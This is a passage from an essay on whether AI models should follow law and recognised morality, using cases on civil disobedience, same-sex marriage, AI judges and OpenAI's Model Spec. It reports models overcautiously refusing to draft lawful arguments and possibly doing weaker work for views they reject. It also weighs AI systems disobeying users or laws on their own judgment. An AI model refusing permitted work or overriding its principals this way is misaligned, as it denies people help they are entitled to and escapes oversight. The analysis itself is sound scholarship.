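If the AI took this to mean past rulings, it would have said yes. It could have cited the 1965 decision and judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, from 1976, 1983 and 1984. If the later judges had mostly copied the earlier ones, the list would have been less impressive than it looked. The AI would probably have given the same answer in 2001, because one local administrative court could not overrule the federal courts. It would have changed its answer only when the Act came into force.

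If the AI had surveyed current opinion instead, it might have said no, because it would have found the 68% poll, the official tolerance and the sympathetic press. But the poll measured support for legal recognition, and people can want the law to recognise something they consider wrong, as some of the court's Christian respondents did. An AI that looked for moral approval could have found much less of it in the same population.

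The AI might also have looked to the values in the constitution. As Grupp and Stelkens explain, German courts have used both these values and the feelings of the majority to decide what offends good morals. The Federal Administrative Court disallowed peep shows because they degraded women to objects, and live sex on stage because it offended most people. But the constitution would not have settled the café question, because both sides relied on human dignity.

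| What the AI defers to | Günter R., 1957 | Café Pssst, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Past rulings | Immoral | Immoral |
| Majority opinion | Probably immoral | Possibly not immoral, depending on the question |
| Opinion, if only a clear consensus counts as condemnation | Probably immoral | Not immoral |
| Constitutional values | Immoral, as the court read them | Disputed |

A developer who writes "defer to legal morality" has not chosen between these rows. That choice would have decided whether the AI helped Weigmann, and she might not have known which row the developer had chosen. The prediction rule partly avoids this problem, because under it the AI only has to predict what a court would hold.

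### Challengers who are still a minority

Following current opinion would have served Weigmann better than following precedent, but she sued late in a long campaign. Kassandra e.V. began in 1987 with about a dozen women. The next year, the regional government forbade the city of Nuremberg to fund the association, and members of the Bavarian parliament debated whether the association would spend public money on red plush beds. An AI that surveyed opinion in Bavaria then could easily have concluded that society condemned the women's work and declined to help them argue otherwise. It would have helped them only after they and others had done much of the persuading.

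Günter R. would have fared worse, because past rulings and, very probably, public opinion were against him. The lenient version, which counts only a clear consensus as condemnation, helps a minority once it is large enough to be noticed, but he had only a few foreign statutes and some experts on his side. One of them, the psychiatrist Ernst Kretschmer, pointed towards decriminalising homosexuality between adults. The court replied that this might matter for future reform but not for whether the existing law was constitutional. Parliament legalised sex between men over 21 in 1969.

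An AI that did not have to share the accepted morality could have helped both Weigmann and Günter R. It could have told Weigmann that the federal courts were against her but that the legal test depended on what people thought, and then helped her collect statements like the 14 she gave the court. It would have had to tell Günter R. that he would probably lose, but it could still have helped him argue that a tradition of punishing people does not prove that the public wants them punished.

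## Civil disobedience and an AI that will not join it

Weigmann and Günter R. asked courts to change the standard. In Birmingham in 1963, King and his fellow marchers defied a court order, and they would have gone on opposing segregation however the judges ruled. Litigants can often get a ruling without breaking the law, but civil disobedience requires breaking it because the breach is itself the protest. An AI that followed the own-conduct rule or the assistance rule could therefore have helped with both German lawsuits, but not with planning the march.

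### Disobedients, litigants and evaders

A test-case litigant claims that a law is invalid, while a civil disobedient claims that it is wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls wrote that the civil disobedient, unlike the test-case litigant, is prepared to go on opposing the law even if the courts uphold it. A covert evader, such as a shopkeeper who hides income from the tax office, wants to benefit from breaking the law and hopes nobody finds out.

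American protesters often disobey a law while also challenging it in court. As *Uncivil Obedience* recounts, the lawyer Charles Black argued in 1965 that protesters who invoke the federal Constitution against a state law may be making "a mere claim of legal right". Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955, and the next year the Supreme Court held bus segregation unconstitutional. On Black's view, she may not have disobeyed any valid law. Most theorists still count protests like hers as civil disobedience, because the protesters were addressing the public as well as a judge.

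Rawls defined civil disobedience narrowly, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law by people who give the authorities fair warning and remain loyal to the legal system as a whole. He also set conditions for justifying it, which Brownlee (2023) summarised in *Expert Report* for a Canadian court trying climate protesters. The dissenters must be defending principles of justice, they must have no better option left, and they must coordinate with other dissenting groups, because a just constitution might not survive if every group with a good claim disobeyed at once.

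Brownlee notes that many later philosophers have loosened the definition of civil disobedience. People who warn the police often don't get to carry out their protest, and a requirement of loyalty to the legal system would exclude Gandhi, who wanted to end British rule.

In the "Letter from Birmingham Jail", written after his arrest on April 12, 1963, King followed Augustine and Aquinas in holding that an unjust law conflicts with a higher moral law. *Martin Luther King, Jr., Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Civil Disobedience Reconsidered* (Boyd, 2026) points out that King also judged laws by their form. He considered a law unjust if a majority imposed it on a minority but did not obey it itself, if the minority had no say in making it, or if officials applied it arbitrarily. King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to ...".

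An AI could check some of King's formal tests without having an opinion on segregation. For example, it could have used the voting rolls to establish that Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting in 1963.

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas rejects the demand for civility and argues that serious injustice can also justify covert or evasive disobedience. People who hid escaped slaves in the United States, for example, could hardly have told the authorities what they were doing. Her argument is hard to answer on ethical grounds. But openness gives an AI evidence that a breach isn't ordinary crime, because a burglar won't tell the police beforehand. If an AI also helped with covert breaches, it would have to distinguish rescuers from smugglers on little more than their word.

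### Citizens who act on their own reading of the law

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended disobedience to laws of doubtful validity in *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience*, published in The New York Review in June 1968. He was writing about Americans who refused the draft for the Vietnam War. He considered what a citizen should do when lawyers reasonably disagree about whether a statute is valid. She could assume it is valid and obey, follow her own judgment until the highest court ruled against her, or keep following her judgment even after that, taking the ruling seriously but remembering that courts sometimes reverse themselves.

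Dworkin preferred the last of these. He argued that if citizens always obeyed when in doubt, courts would lose their main source of moral challenges, and the law would become less fair. Disobedience gives judges a chance to reconsider a doubtful law and hear from people who can explain what is wrong with it. In 1940, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court let schools compel pupils to salute the flag, but it reversed itself three years later after Jehovah's Witnesses kept refusing.

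An AI following the prediction rule is less generous, because it would refuse to help a citizen whose reading of the law is reasonable but will probably lose in court. Dworkin's argument supports a threshold lower than 50%, but it doesn't support an AI that supplies the reading itself. Courts learn from many citizens thinking separately, and they would learn much less if a thousand defendants had taken the same theory from one model.

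Dworkin wanted officials to respond leniently, for instance by changing the law or adjusting sentences, but not when the disobedience violates someone else's rights. The government may not excuse a man who blocks a schoolhouse door to keep out a Black pupil, even if he sincerely reads the Constitution differently.

### A mayor and a county clerk

On February 12, 2004, San Francisco began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples on the instructions of its mayor, Gavin Newsom. California law limited marriage to a man and a woman, but Newsom said the state constitution's promise of equal protection came first. The clerk's office rewrote the forms, and about 4,000 couples married before March 11, when the California Supreme Court ordered the city to stop and it complied.

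In August the court held that local officials may not disregard a statute merely because they think it unconstitutional. It declared the marriages void and left open whether the ban was valid. It added that the city could have refused a couple a license and advised them to sue, which is how *Perez v. Sharp* began. The city and several couples did sue, and on May 15, 2008, the same court struck down the ban four to three, relying heavily on *Perez*. Voters restored the ban that November, and same-sex weddings did not resume until 2013.

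The weddings led to the litigation and showed the public thousands of couples who wanted to marry. But the 2008 ruling did not depend on the void licences.

Kim Davis, the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone after *Obergefell* in June 2015. She said her Christian faith forbade her to put her name on a same-sex couple's licence, and she told her deputies not to issue licences either. A federal judge ordered her to resume. She refused, and on September 3 he jailed her for contempt. Her deputies then began issuing licences, and the judge released her after five days on condition that she did not interfere with them. In 2016 Kentucky's legislature removed the clerk's name from the licence form.

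Suppose Newsom and Davis had each asked an AI to draft the instructions to their staff. A developer could try several rules to make the AI help Newsom and refuse Davis without relying on any view of same-sex marriage. The table also includes King as a check.

| The AI helps only people who | Newsom, 2004 | Davis, 2015 | King, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act openly | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Accept a personal penalty | Unclear: he faced none | Helps: she went to jail | Helps: he went to jail |
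| Stop when a court orders it | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Act on a question the highest court has left open | Helps | Refuses | Helps: the parade ordinance was of doubtful validity |
| Withhold nothing the law gives to others | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Belong to a group shut out of making the law | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

So a neutral rule can distinguish between the two officials. But the rule about court orders also excludes King, whose contempt conviction the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1967, two years before it struck down the ordinance behind the order. Anyone who likes these rules because they favour Newsom also has to accept the other people they favour. A mayor who sincerely believed that the Second Amendment required him to issue gun permits in defiance of state law could pass every test that Newsom passes. In 2004, the California court made a similar comparison to an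 official who refuses to enforce restrictions on assault weapons.

The two remaining rules that separate Newsom from Davis fail badly in an older case. A federal marshal who refused to return an escaped slave in 1860 would have been withholding something the law gave the slaveholder, and the Supreme Court had upheld the Fugitive Slave Act the year before. An AI following either rule would have refused to help the marshal, as it would have refused Davis. A developer could add an exception for slavery, as Kolt and colleagues in effect do, but would then be judging the cause.

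Dworkin later looked for a middle way in a "working theory" that would classify disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, not by the merits of the cause. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to him, supports that aim but rejects his political conclusion about protests against nuclear weapons. Dworkin's approach is useful in Davis's case. A person whose conscience forbids her to sign something has a claim to be excused from signing it, whatever others think of her reasons, but that claim does not cover Davis's order to her deputies. An AI could have helped her lawfully ask the legislature to remove her name from the form and refused to draft the order.

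If AI agents had been doing the clerks' work, Newsom and Davis would both have failed. A law-following agent would have declined to issue licences in San Francisco and kept issuing them in Rowan County after Davis told it to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues want this even-handedness from government agents. It comes from obeying the law in both places, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks one of the officials was right to disobey.

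### Does law need disobedience as evolution needs variation?

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, citing Custers's *The right to break the law?* (2023).

Custers, a legal scholar at Leiden University, worries about technology that makes enforcement perfect. Surveillance can detect nearly every offence. Designers can also make an offence physically impossible, which Custers calls technoregulation. Speed bumps do this for speeding, and software does it by keeping drones away from airports. When nobody breaks a rule, nobody argues with an officer or explains to a judge why the rule is unfair, and lawmakers may not notice that it has gone out of date.

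He compares this with evolution. Mutation and sexual reproduction give a species genetic variation, and natural selection keeps the variants that suit their surroundings. Species with more variation generally survive better. In a legal system, he argues, civil disobedience, patchy enforcement and judges' discretion supply the variation, and courts and legislators select from it. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and several have since repealed them.

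Brownlee describes a Canadian case that fits this account well. Henry Morgentaler performed abortions in breach of the criminal code and called it civil disobedience. Three Montreal juries accepted his defence that the procedure was medically necessary, and in 1988 Canada's Supreme Court upheld a later acquittal, which led to decriminalisation. If software had locked his clinic's equipment, he could not have performed the abortions, and no jury would have heard his defence.

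The analogy is weak in other respects. Mutations are random, whereas challengers choose which laws to break and when. Griswold's one clinic did more to change the law than thousands of couples who quietly bought contraceptives, so a legal system may be able to adapt with far fewer deviations than a species needs. Some legal variation also arises without lawbreaking. American states have different constitutions and statutes, and the couples in Hawaii and Massachusetts got their rulings without breaking the law.

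Selection doesn't favour justice either. Custers acknowledges that evolution is not the same as improvement and that most deviations, like most mutations, are not beneficial. Davis's refusal was also a deviation, and Kentucky's legislature kept part of it when changing the form. The theory gives no reason to prefer Newsom's deviation to hers.

Strict obedience can also expose a bad rule. *Uncivil Obedience* describes how, in April 1993, a group of Californian motorists protested against the 55-mile-an-hour limit by driving at exactly that speed, which infuriated the drivers behind them. Law-following machines might expose bad rules by accident. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that won't exceed the limit in a medical emergency. If millions of cars behaved like this, legislators would soon hear complaints. But this works only when obedience inconveniences many people,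 and most Georgians would not have noticed if everyone had obeyed the state's sodomy law.

Custers also proposes a narrower remedy than his title suggests. He calls a right to break the law an oxymoron, because rules are pointless if people can decide for themselves which to follow. He wants police officers and judges to keep the discretion not to enforce a rule, and to give their reasons when they use it. His argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of enforcement, but it doesn't show that an AI should break laws or even help people break them.

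An assistant's refusal to plan a sit-in isn't technoregulation, since the protesters can still walk in and sit down. A refusal comes closer to technoregulation when the AI controls something they need, such as the car, the payment or the office that issues licences. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their proposal as "regulation by design", and they too use the speed bump as an example.

### An AI's disobedience and a person's

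"AI disobedience" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the phrase for an AI that overrides its user's instructions. An AI that refused to plan King's march would be disobedient in this sense while obeying the law. The phrase could also mean an AI that breaks the law on its own initiative, or one that helps a person who has decided to break it.

Kolt and colleagues write that the "resistibility" of law is "a feature, not a bug". They note that the law sometimes excuses a breach, as with the defence of necessity, and that some civil disobedience is morally desirable. They don't settle whether an AI should resist the law itself or only help people who do, and the two need different justifications.

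An AI acting alone can't meet the conditions under which Rawls and King defended civil disobedience. It can't go to jail, so it can't show its sincerity by accepting a penalty. It would also have trouble meeting Rawls's requirement of coordination. If a model concluded that a tax was unjust, every copy might stop paying it at once, in every office that used the model. No protest movement has been able to act so uniformly, and the members of a movement have more chance to talk each other out of it.

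When a person disobeys the law with an AI's help, the decision is hers, and she can still explain herself in court and accept the punishment. The prospect of punishment also discourages her from breaking the law frivolously. A developer could therefore forbid an AI to break the law on its own judgment and still let it give limited help to an open, nonviolent protest. Allowing that help would require an exception to the own-conduct rule, as with test cases.

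An AI might also decline to take part in something lawful but wrong. *Uncivil Obedience* follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in distinguishing civil disobedience from conscientious objection, in which a person refuses to take part in a wrong but does not necessarily seek to change the law. An AI that refused to process deportations under a genocidal decree would be a conscientious objector. Refusing is safer than active disobedience if the AI passes the task to a human official and tells her why. If no human can take over, its refusal amounts to a veto, like Davis's order to her deputies.

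### The case for refusing

The simplest defence of a law-following AI is that people can still disobey the law without its help. Rosa Parks did so by refusing to give up her seat on a bus. Gandhi walked 240 miles to the sea in 1930 and, with thousands of followers, collected salt in breach of the Salt Act. Protesters would lose an AI's help with planning and writing if it refused, but they could still march.

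Most people who want help breaking a law are also unlike Gandhi. *Position* (2026) argues that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud, theft and bribery, and shifts costs onto others. An AI would have trouble picking out the exceptions. Suppose one in a thousand such requests comes from a sincere disobedient, and the AI recognises 95% of these but mistakes 5% of the others for sincere. Fewer than 2% of the people it helped would be sincere. If it also required a plan to notify the police and stand trial, and this cut the 5% to 0.1%, the sincere share would rise sharply, but only to about half.

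An AI that chooses which laws deserve obedience would also be dangerous. Its choices would reflect its training, so the developer would in effect be deciding which laws bind people. Users would learn which moral arguments persuade it. It might also reach an odd conclusion that a human official would have dropped after talking to colleagues, and then act on it everywhere. Kolt and colleagues share this worry and mention aligning AI with international human rights as an alternative. That would at least give the AI a public text to follow where domestic law violates those rights. But Newsom could have cited that text in support of equality, and Davis in support of freedom of religion.

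These reasons are strong against an AI that disobeys on its own judgment, but weaker against one that helps under a fixed rule, because the developer can publish the rule and anyone can check whether it treats opposing causes alike.

The argument that people can still disobey will also weaken as AI agents replace them at work. A law-following agent could refuse a would-be dictator's illegal order, as a human clerk might and as O'Keefe and colleagues intend. It would not refuse a cruel but legal order, as some clerks would, unless its developer had provided for conscientious objection. The San Francisco weddings, too, needed clerks willing to issue the licences.

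*Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that current models refuse to help users evade even unjust and absurd rules, so they may be stricter than this defence requires. An AI that declined to plan King's Good Friday march could still have told him the penalty for contempt, helped his lawyers challenge the court order and found money for bail. It could also have helped him edit "Letter from Birmingham Jail" four days after his arrest, provided it had not taken its moral views from Alabama's courts.

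## Advocates who argue against the recognised standard

Of the four rules, only moral deference would make a model refuse to help people who merely argue against the recognised standard, as King did in the "Letter from Birmingham Jail". But a model trained to avoid controversy or to be wary of weak legal claims may also refuse many of these people, even if it has not been trained to follow the courts' moral views.

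### How weak an argument may be

American lawyers may ask a court to change the law even when they expect to lose. Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules requires a case to have a basis that is "not frivolous", and a good-faith argument for extending, modifying or reversing existing law meets that requirement. Under an official comment to the rule, a position is not frivolous just because the lawyer believes the client will lose. Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets a similar minimum for papers in federal civil cases.

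Rule 11 also used to require a "good faith" argument. In 1993 its drafters replaced "good faith" with "nonfrivolous" so that sincerity alone would no longer excuse a hopeless filing. In its notes, the advisory committee tells judges to consider whether the lawyer found any support in minority opinions or law review articles, or by consulting other lawyers. A dissent or an article therefore makes it easier for a later lawyer to bring the same argument to court.

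This is a much lower bar than being likely to win. All ten of the challengers with a 5% chance could have filed suit if they had standing. A man who argues that his wages are not income, and so not taxable, can expect a fine, because courts have rejected that theory many times and no serious legal opinion supports it. His chances are poor, as Richard Baker's were in 1971, but Baker had an argument from *Loving* that deserved an answer. An AI that considered only the odds of winning might treat the two men alike.

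Even an AI that applied the right test could have made a mistake about Baker. He had no earlier ruling in favour of a same-sex couple to cite, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought his case raised no substantial federal question. New arguments often look frivolous because nobody has yet written anything to support them. A developer should therefore want an AI to draft in doubtful cases and explain the doubt to the user. Courts have ways to deal with bad filings. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must normally first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the paper. Lawyers must also tell the court about controlling precedents against them if the other side has not, so a well-drafted brief for a losing position need not mislead anyone.

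These rules cover only court papers. An essay, a speech or a student thesis doesn't have to meet even this low standard.

### A student paper on marriage

In 1983 Evan Wolfson, a student at Harvard Law School, wrote a thesis arguing that the Constitution entitled same-sex couples to marry. No country then allowed it. Wolfson had trouble finding a professor to supervise the paper, and it got a B. He thought that asking for marriage would itself change how people saw gay couples, because it would describe their lives in the familiar terms of love and commitment.

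Many gay-rights lawyers disagreed with Wolfson. Some thought the country wasn't ready, and others disliked marriage as an institution. Wolfson went to work for Lambda Legal, which declined to bring the Hawaii couples' case. A local civil-rights lawyer, Dan Foley, took it, and Wolfson later joined him as co-counsel. The couples won at trial, but voters then undid the victory, which suggested that a court ruling would not last without public support.

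Wolfson founded the Freedom to Marry campaign in 2003. Two years later, several organisations agreed on a plan to work through the states before asking the U.S. Supreme Court for a national ruling. They aimed for ten states with same-sex marriage, ten with civil unions, ten with some lesser protection, and progress in public opinion in the other twenty. The campaign later found that talking about legal benefits persuaded fewer people than talking about love and commitment, and changed its advertising.

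Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996, 53% in 2011 and 60% in May 2015, a month before *Obergefell*. Voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington State approved it in 2012. Public opinion had therefore shifted before the Supreme Court ruled, although most Americans were still opposed when the Massachusetts court ruled for the Goodridges. The campaign can't explain the whole shift, since over the same years millions of people learned that a friend or relative was gay.

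Scholars had started to change the standard on sodomy even earlier, without a lawsuit. In 1955 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, recommended in a draft model criminal code that states stop punishing private sex between consenting adults. It argued that sodomy laws punished private conduct that harmed nobody, and that police enforced them arbitrarily. Illinois followed this code when it repealed its sodomy law in 1961.

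### A dissent that became the law

Justice Stevens's dissent in *Bowers* shows that a losing argument can still be useful. Georgia's sodomy law covered everyone, including married couples, but the state defended it only as applied to gay people. Stevens first concluded from the contraception cases that Georgia could not ban the conduct for everyone, and he pointed out that tradition had not saved the bans on interracial marriage. Georgia therefore needed a reason to enforce the law only against gay people, and he did not think dislike of a group counted as one.

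Two justices joined Stevens's dissent in *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986. The dissent had no binding force until 2003, when Kennedy wrote for the majority in *Lawrence v. Texas* that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling" in *Bowers*.

An AI that took its morality from court rulings would have had to treat the 1987 dissent as a view the law had rejected. A lawyer reading the dissent under Rule 11 would have treated it as support for the next case. Both readings were accurate, and a useful assistant would have given the lawyer both. Developers who train models on judicial opinions therefore have to be careful with dissents, because a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority may learn to treat every dissent as a mistake.

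### Why bring a suit that will lose?

Jules Lobel, a law professor who had lost several suits against American military interventions, defended such suits in *Success Without Victory* (2003). He thinks lawyers judge a suit too narrowly when they ask only whether the client won. A losing suit can publicise a grievance, give a movement something to organise around, and preserve an argument for later judges. One of his examples is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which a group of New Orleans citizens challenged segregated railway carriages and lost seven to one. For decades, opponents of segregation cited the dissent by Justice John Marshall Harlan, grandfather of the Harlan who dissented in *Poe*.

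The loss in *Plessy* also did harm. It gave segregation the Supreme Court's approval for more than half a century, and the people who lived under it might well have preferred no ruling. Lobel's view is also hard to test, because almost any defeat can look useful once somebody has finally won. But he is right that a client may want more from a lawsuit than a favourable judgment. An AI that tells her she has a 5% chance of winning should also ask what she hopes a loss would achieve.

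### Drafting the argument

An AI can draft the argument for a challenge to the recognised standard, assess the argument's merit, or decide the case. Deference to the law does the least harm in drafting, because the user has already chosen the position and an opponent will attack it. Under the American Bar Association's rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's moral views, and a model can draft on the same basis.

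The main danger is that the model will refuse to draft such arguments. *InspireDebate* (2025), a project to train models for debating, reports that two small open models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen-1.5B, frequently declined to argue sensitive topics, including the motion "We should abandon marriage", which is legal to defend. The paper attributes the refusals to safety training. Versions of similar models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 largely avoided the problem, so the refusals do not seem to be an unavoidable result of making a model safe. The models are very small by current standards, and their refusals are weak evidence of what a leading model would do with the same motion.

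*MillStone* (2025) tested whether models would take a side on a controversial issue. Some refused often, for example in 74% of trials on reparations for slavery, while others hardly ever did. The refusals disappeared when the researchers put arguments into the prompt, even balanced arguments for both sides. An advocate who gets a refusal might therefore do better by adding a few arguments of her own, although taking a side is not the same task as writing a brief for one.

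A model might also agree to help but do the job badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. If this holds for legal drafting, a model that shared the courts' morality could write Wolfson a weaker thesis than it would write for his opponent. He would have trouble noticing, because he would see only his own draft. A developer could check by asking a model to write both sides of many disputes and having lawyers grade the drafts without knowing which side the model favours.

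### Assessing the argument

A legal aid office with fifty applicants and time for ten cases might ask an AI which claims are worth taking. If the AI ranked them by their chance of success, it would put claims that challenge the recognised standard near the bottom. The office might then never read the arguments for them, which could have much the same effect as the AI refusing to help those applicants.

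*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% said they used AI for legal research. A judge who asks an AI tool for a summary of the law may get the settled view without learning that anyone has seriously questioned it. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the apparent neutrality of a model's legal analysis to the legal formalists' old hope of removing human subjectivity from judging. A judge who takes the summary as neutral has little reason to look for dissent that it left out.

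A good assessment would judge the chance of winning separately from the strength of the argument. Suppose a lawyer had asked an AI in late 1990 about challenging a sodomy law in federal court. The AI should have told her that *Bowers* was binding and that she would lose in the lower courts. It should also have told her that four justices had dissented, and that Justice Lewis Powell, who had cast the fifth vote and since retired, had just told a group of law students that he had probably made a mistake. If it had told her only that she would lose, she might have dropped the case.

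### Deciding the case

The risk is greatest if the AI is the judge, because then the advocate has to persuade it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 U.S. federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings but sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students behaved like the model. *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs.

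Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the AI model Claude write and then lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

In 2026 they repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a duller case, a car accident in which the judge must choose which state's law applies. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule (use the law of the place of the accident) or a flexible standard (use the law of the state with the most significant relationship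 to the dispute). Sixty-one federal judges had already decided the same case. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law, as the researchers defined it:

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

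The weaker models did no better than chance, so a high score here partly measures skill at legal reasoning. A flexible standard also leaves judges room to avoid results that seem unfair, so their 52% is not simply a failure. Posner and Saran consider this freedom a strength of human judges.

Neither experiment tested whether an AI judge would have rejected Stevens's argument. A sympathetic defendant gives a judge a reason to be lenient, whereas Stevens gave a legal reason to think that a whole line of decisions was wrong. A model could ignore the first and still be open to the second. Suttle and Lillis (2026) come closer to testing this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took fifteen appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed, had stronger and weaker models argue each side, and measured how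 much the quality of the advocate changed an AI judge's decision. They want a judge who can be persuaded by a good argument but doesn't simply side with the better speaker. They also cite earlier research, not about law, in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. If that carries over to courts, better models may be harder for challengers to persuade.

An AI judge's instructions may matter even more than the advocates who argue before it. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. The humans balanced the two. An advocate like Stevens needs a judge who can consider both at once, because he argues that the law, properly read, already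 forbids the injustice. Caputo describes judges as turning to justice and policy when precedent supports more than one answer, a step that a model would miss if it just picked one precedent and stopped.

Besides formalism, political leanings can affect how models decide cases. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to vote as justices in 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and every model voted to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Such cases usually reach the Court because the law is unclear, which leaves more room for a model's other leanings to affect its vote. These models might be more receptive to a liberal challenger than to a conservative one, and that would be a poor reason to trust them with changes in the law.

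A developer could instead give the model a legal doctrine that allows for change. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, treats its convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning can develop. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked seven models to predict that court's rulings on freedom of assembly. Supplying relevant passages and a map of the court's doctrine brought the models' predicted outcomes and reasons closer to the court's. But the researchers scored the models against the court's actual decisions. That makes sense for predicting rulings, but in 1986 the same method would have counted a model as wrong for agreeing with Stevens.

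How much a precedent-bound AI would hurt an advocate depends on which court it sits in. A trial court has to follow precedent anyway, and Lawrence, having lost in Texas, could still turn to the Supreme Court. If the AI sat on the Supreme Court, or wrote the memos its justices relied on, he might have had no other court to turn to. In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that when the law compels a result that will set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it", but she may add a footnote explaining her objection or urge the appeals court to reconsider. An AI in a lower court could likewise apply the precedent and set out the best argument against it, which the losing side could then use on appeal.

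## What developers instruct and what models do

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In training, people or other AI models grade a model's answers against the document, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those that scored well. Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has too little say in these documents. A norm challenger who asks ChatGPT for help therefore depends partly on what OpenAI's staff decided about illegal acts and contested moral questions.

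OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) covers both subjects in detail. OpenAI has revised it at least twice since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, and some small edits, but no change to the provisions on law. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced a set of tests to measure how closely they do.

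### Two rules about lawbreaking

In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI wrote that a model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", which combined the own-conduct rule with the assistance rule. The 2025 version separates them. A model must operate within the applicable law, which is close to the own-conduct rule. It must also refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, an assistance rule that covers giving guidance or practical steps and even improving a plan the user has already written.

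OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and it ranks the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour above its instruction to obey the law. OpenAI can override the instruction to obey the law through a system message, a message it adds to a conversation, but nobody can override the ban within a conversation.

OpenAI writes "illicit" here instead of "illegal", and the provision does not define the word. A model could take "illicit" to cover conduct that people merely disapprove of, which would bring the model closer to moral deference than OpenAI probably intends.

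If a user announces that he will break a statute, this assistance rule still lets the model tell him that the act is illegal and what could happen to him. But the model should withhold practical information that it would give to anyone else. For example, it should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but not if the user says he wants to build the bomb. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has stated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose.

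Refusing to help users who state an illegal plan is sensible when they want to build a bomb, but awkward when they are planning civil disobedience. Suppose that in 1961 Estelle Griswold had asked a model with this rule how to equip a birth-control clinic, and had explained that she wanted Connecticut to prosecute her. The model should have refused. If she had asked the same question without mentioning Connecticut or her plan, it should have assumed good intentions and helped. People who hide an illegal plan therefore get more help than people who announce it, although Rawls and King both expected civil disobedients to be open.

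OpenAI also says that a model should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense for most requests, since a person with bad intentions will lie. But it rules out a test-case exception in which the AI asks for a draft complaint or a lawyer's name. A developer who wanted that exception would have to change both instructions.

However, OpenAI forbids the model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. If an organiser mentioned a planned sit-in, the model would refuse to help plan it but would not alert the police. OpenAI's staff may refer a case to the police after reviewing it, but only for an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, and a sit-in would be very unlikely to qualify.

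### When the law requires or permits a wrong

OpenAI says its models should follow local law except where it conflicts with a list of things they must never facilitate, including genocide, torture, persecution and mass surveillance. If a government ordered a model to identify members of a minority for arrest, the model should refuse. Kolt and colleagues make a similar exception.

A model that refuses to take part in persecution will not necessarily help the victims. A family hiding from a genocidal government is breaking that government's law. OpenAI promises people easy access to safety-critical information, which might include some of what the family needs. But the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour has no stated exception for unjust laws, and OpenAI tells its models to do nothing when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. A model following these instructions would be less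 dangerous to the family than an AI henchman working for the government, but the family could not count on the model's help.

Under a separate rule for censorship laws, a model that leaves something out because local law requires it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. An advocate in a country that banned arguments for same-sex marriage would then at least know that the law had shaped the answer.

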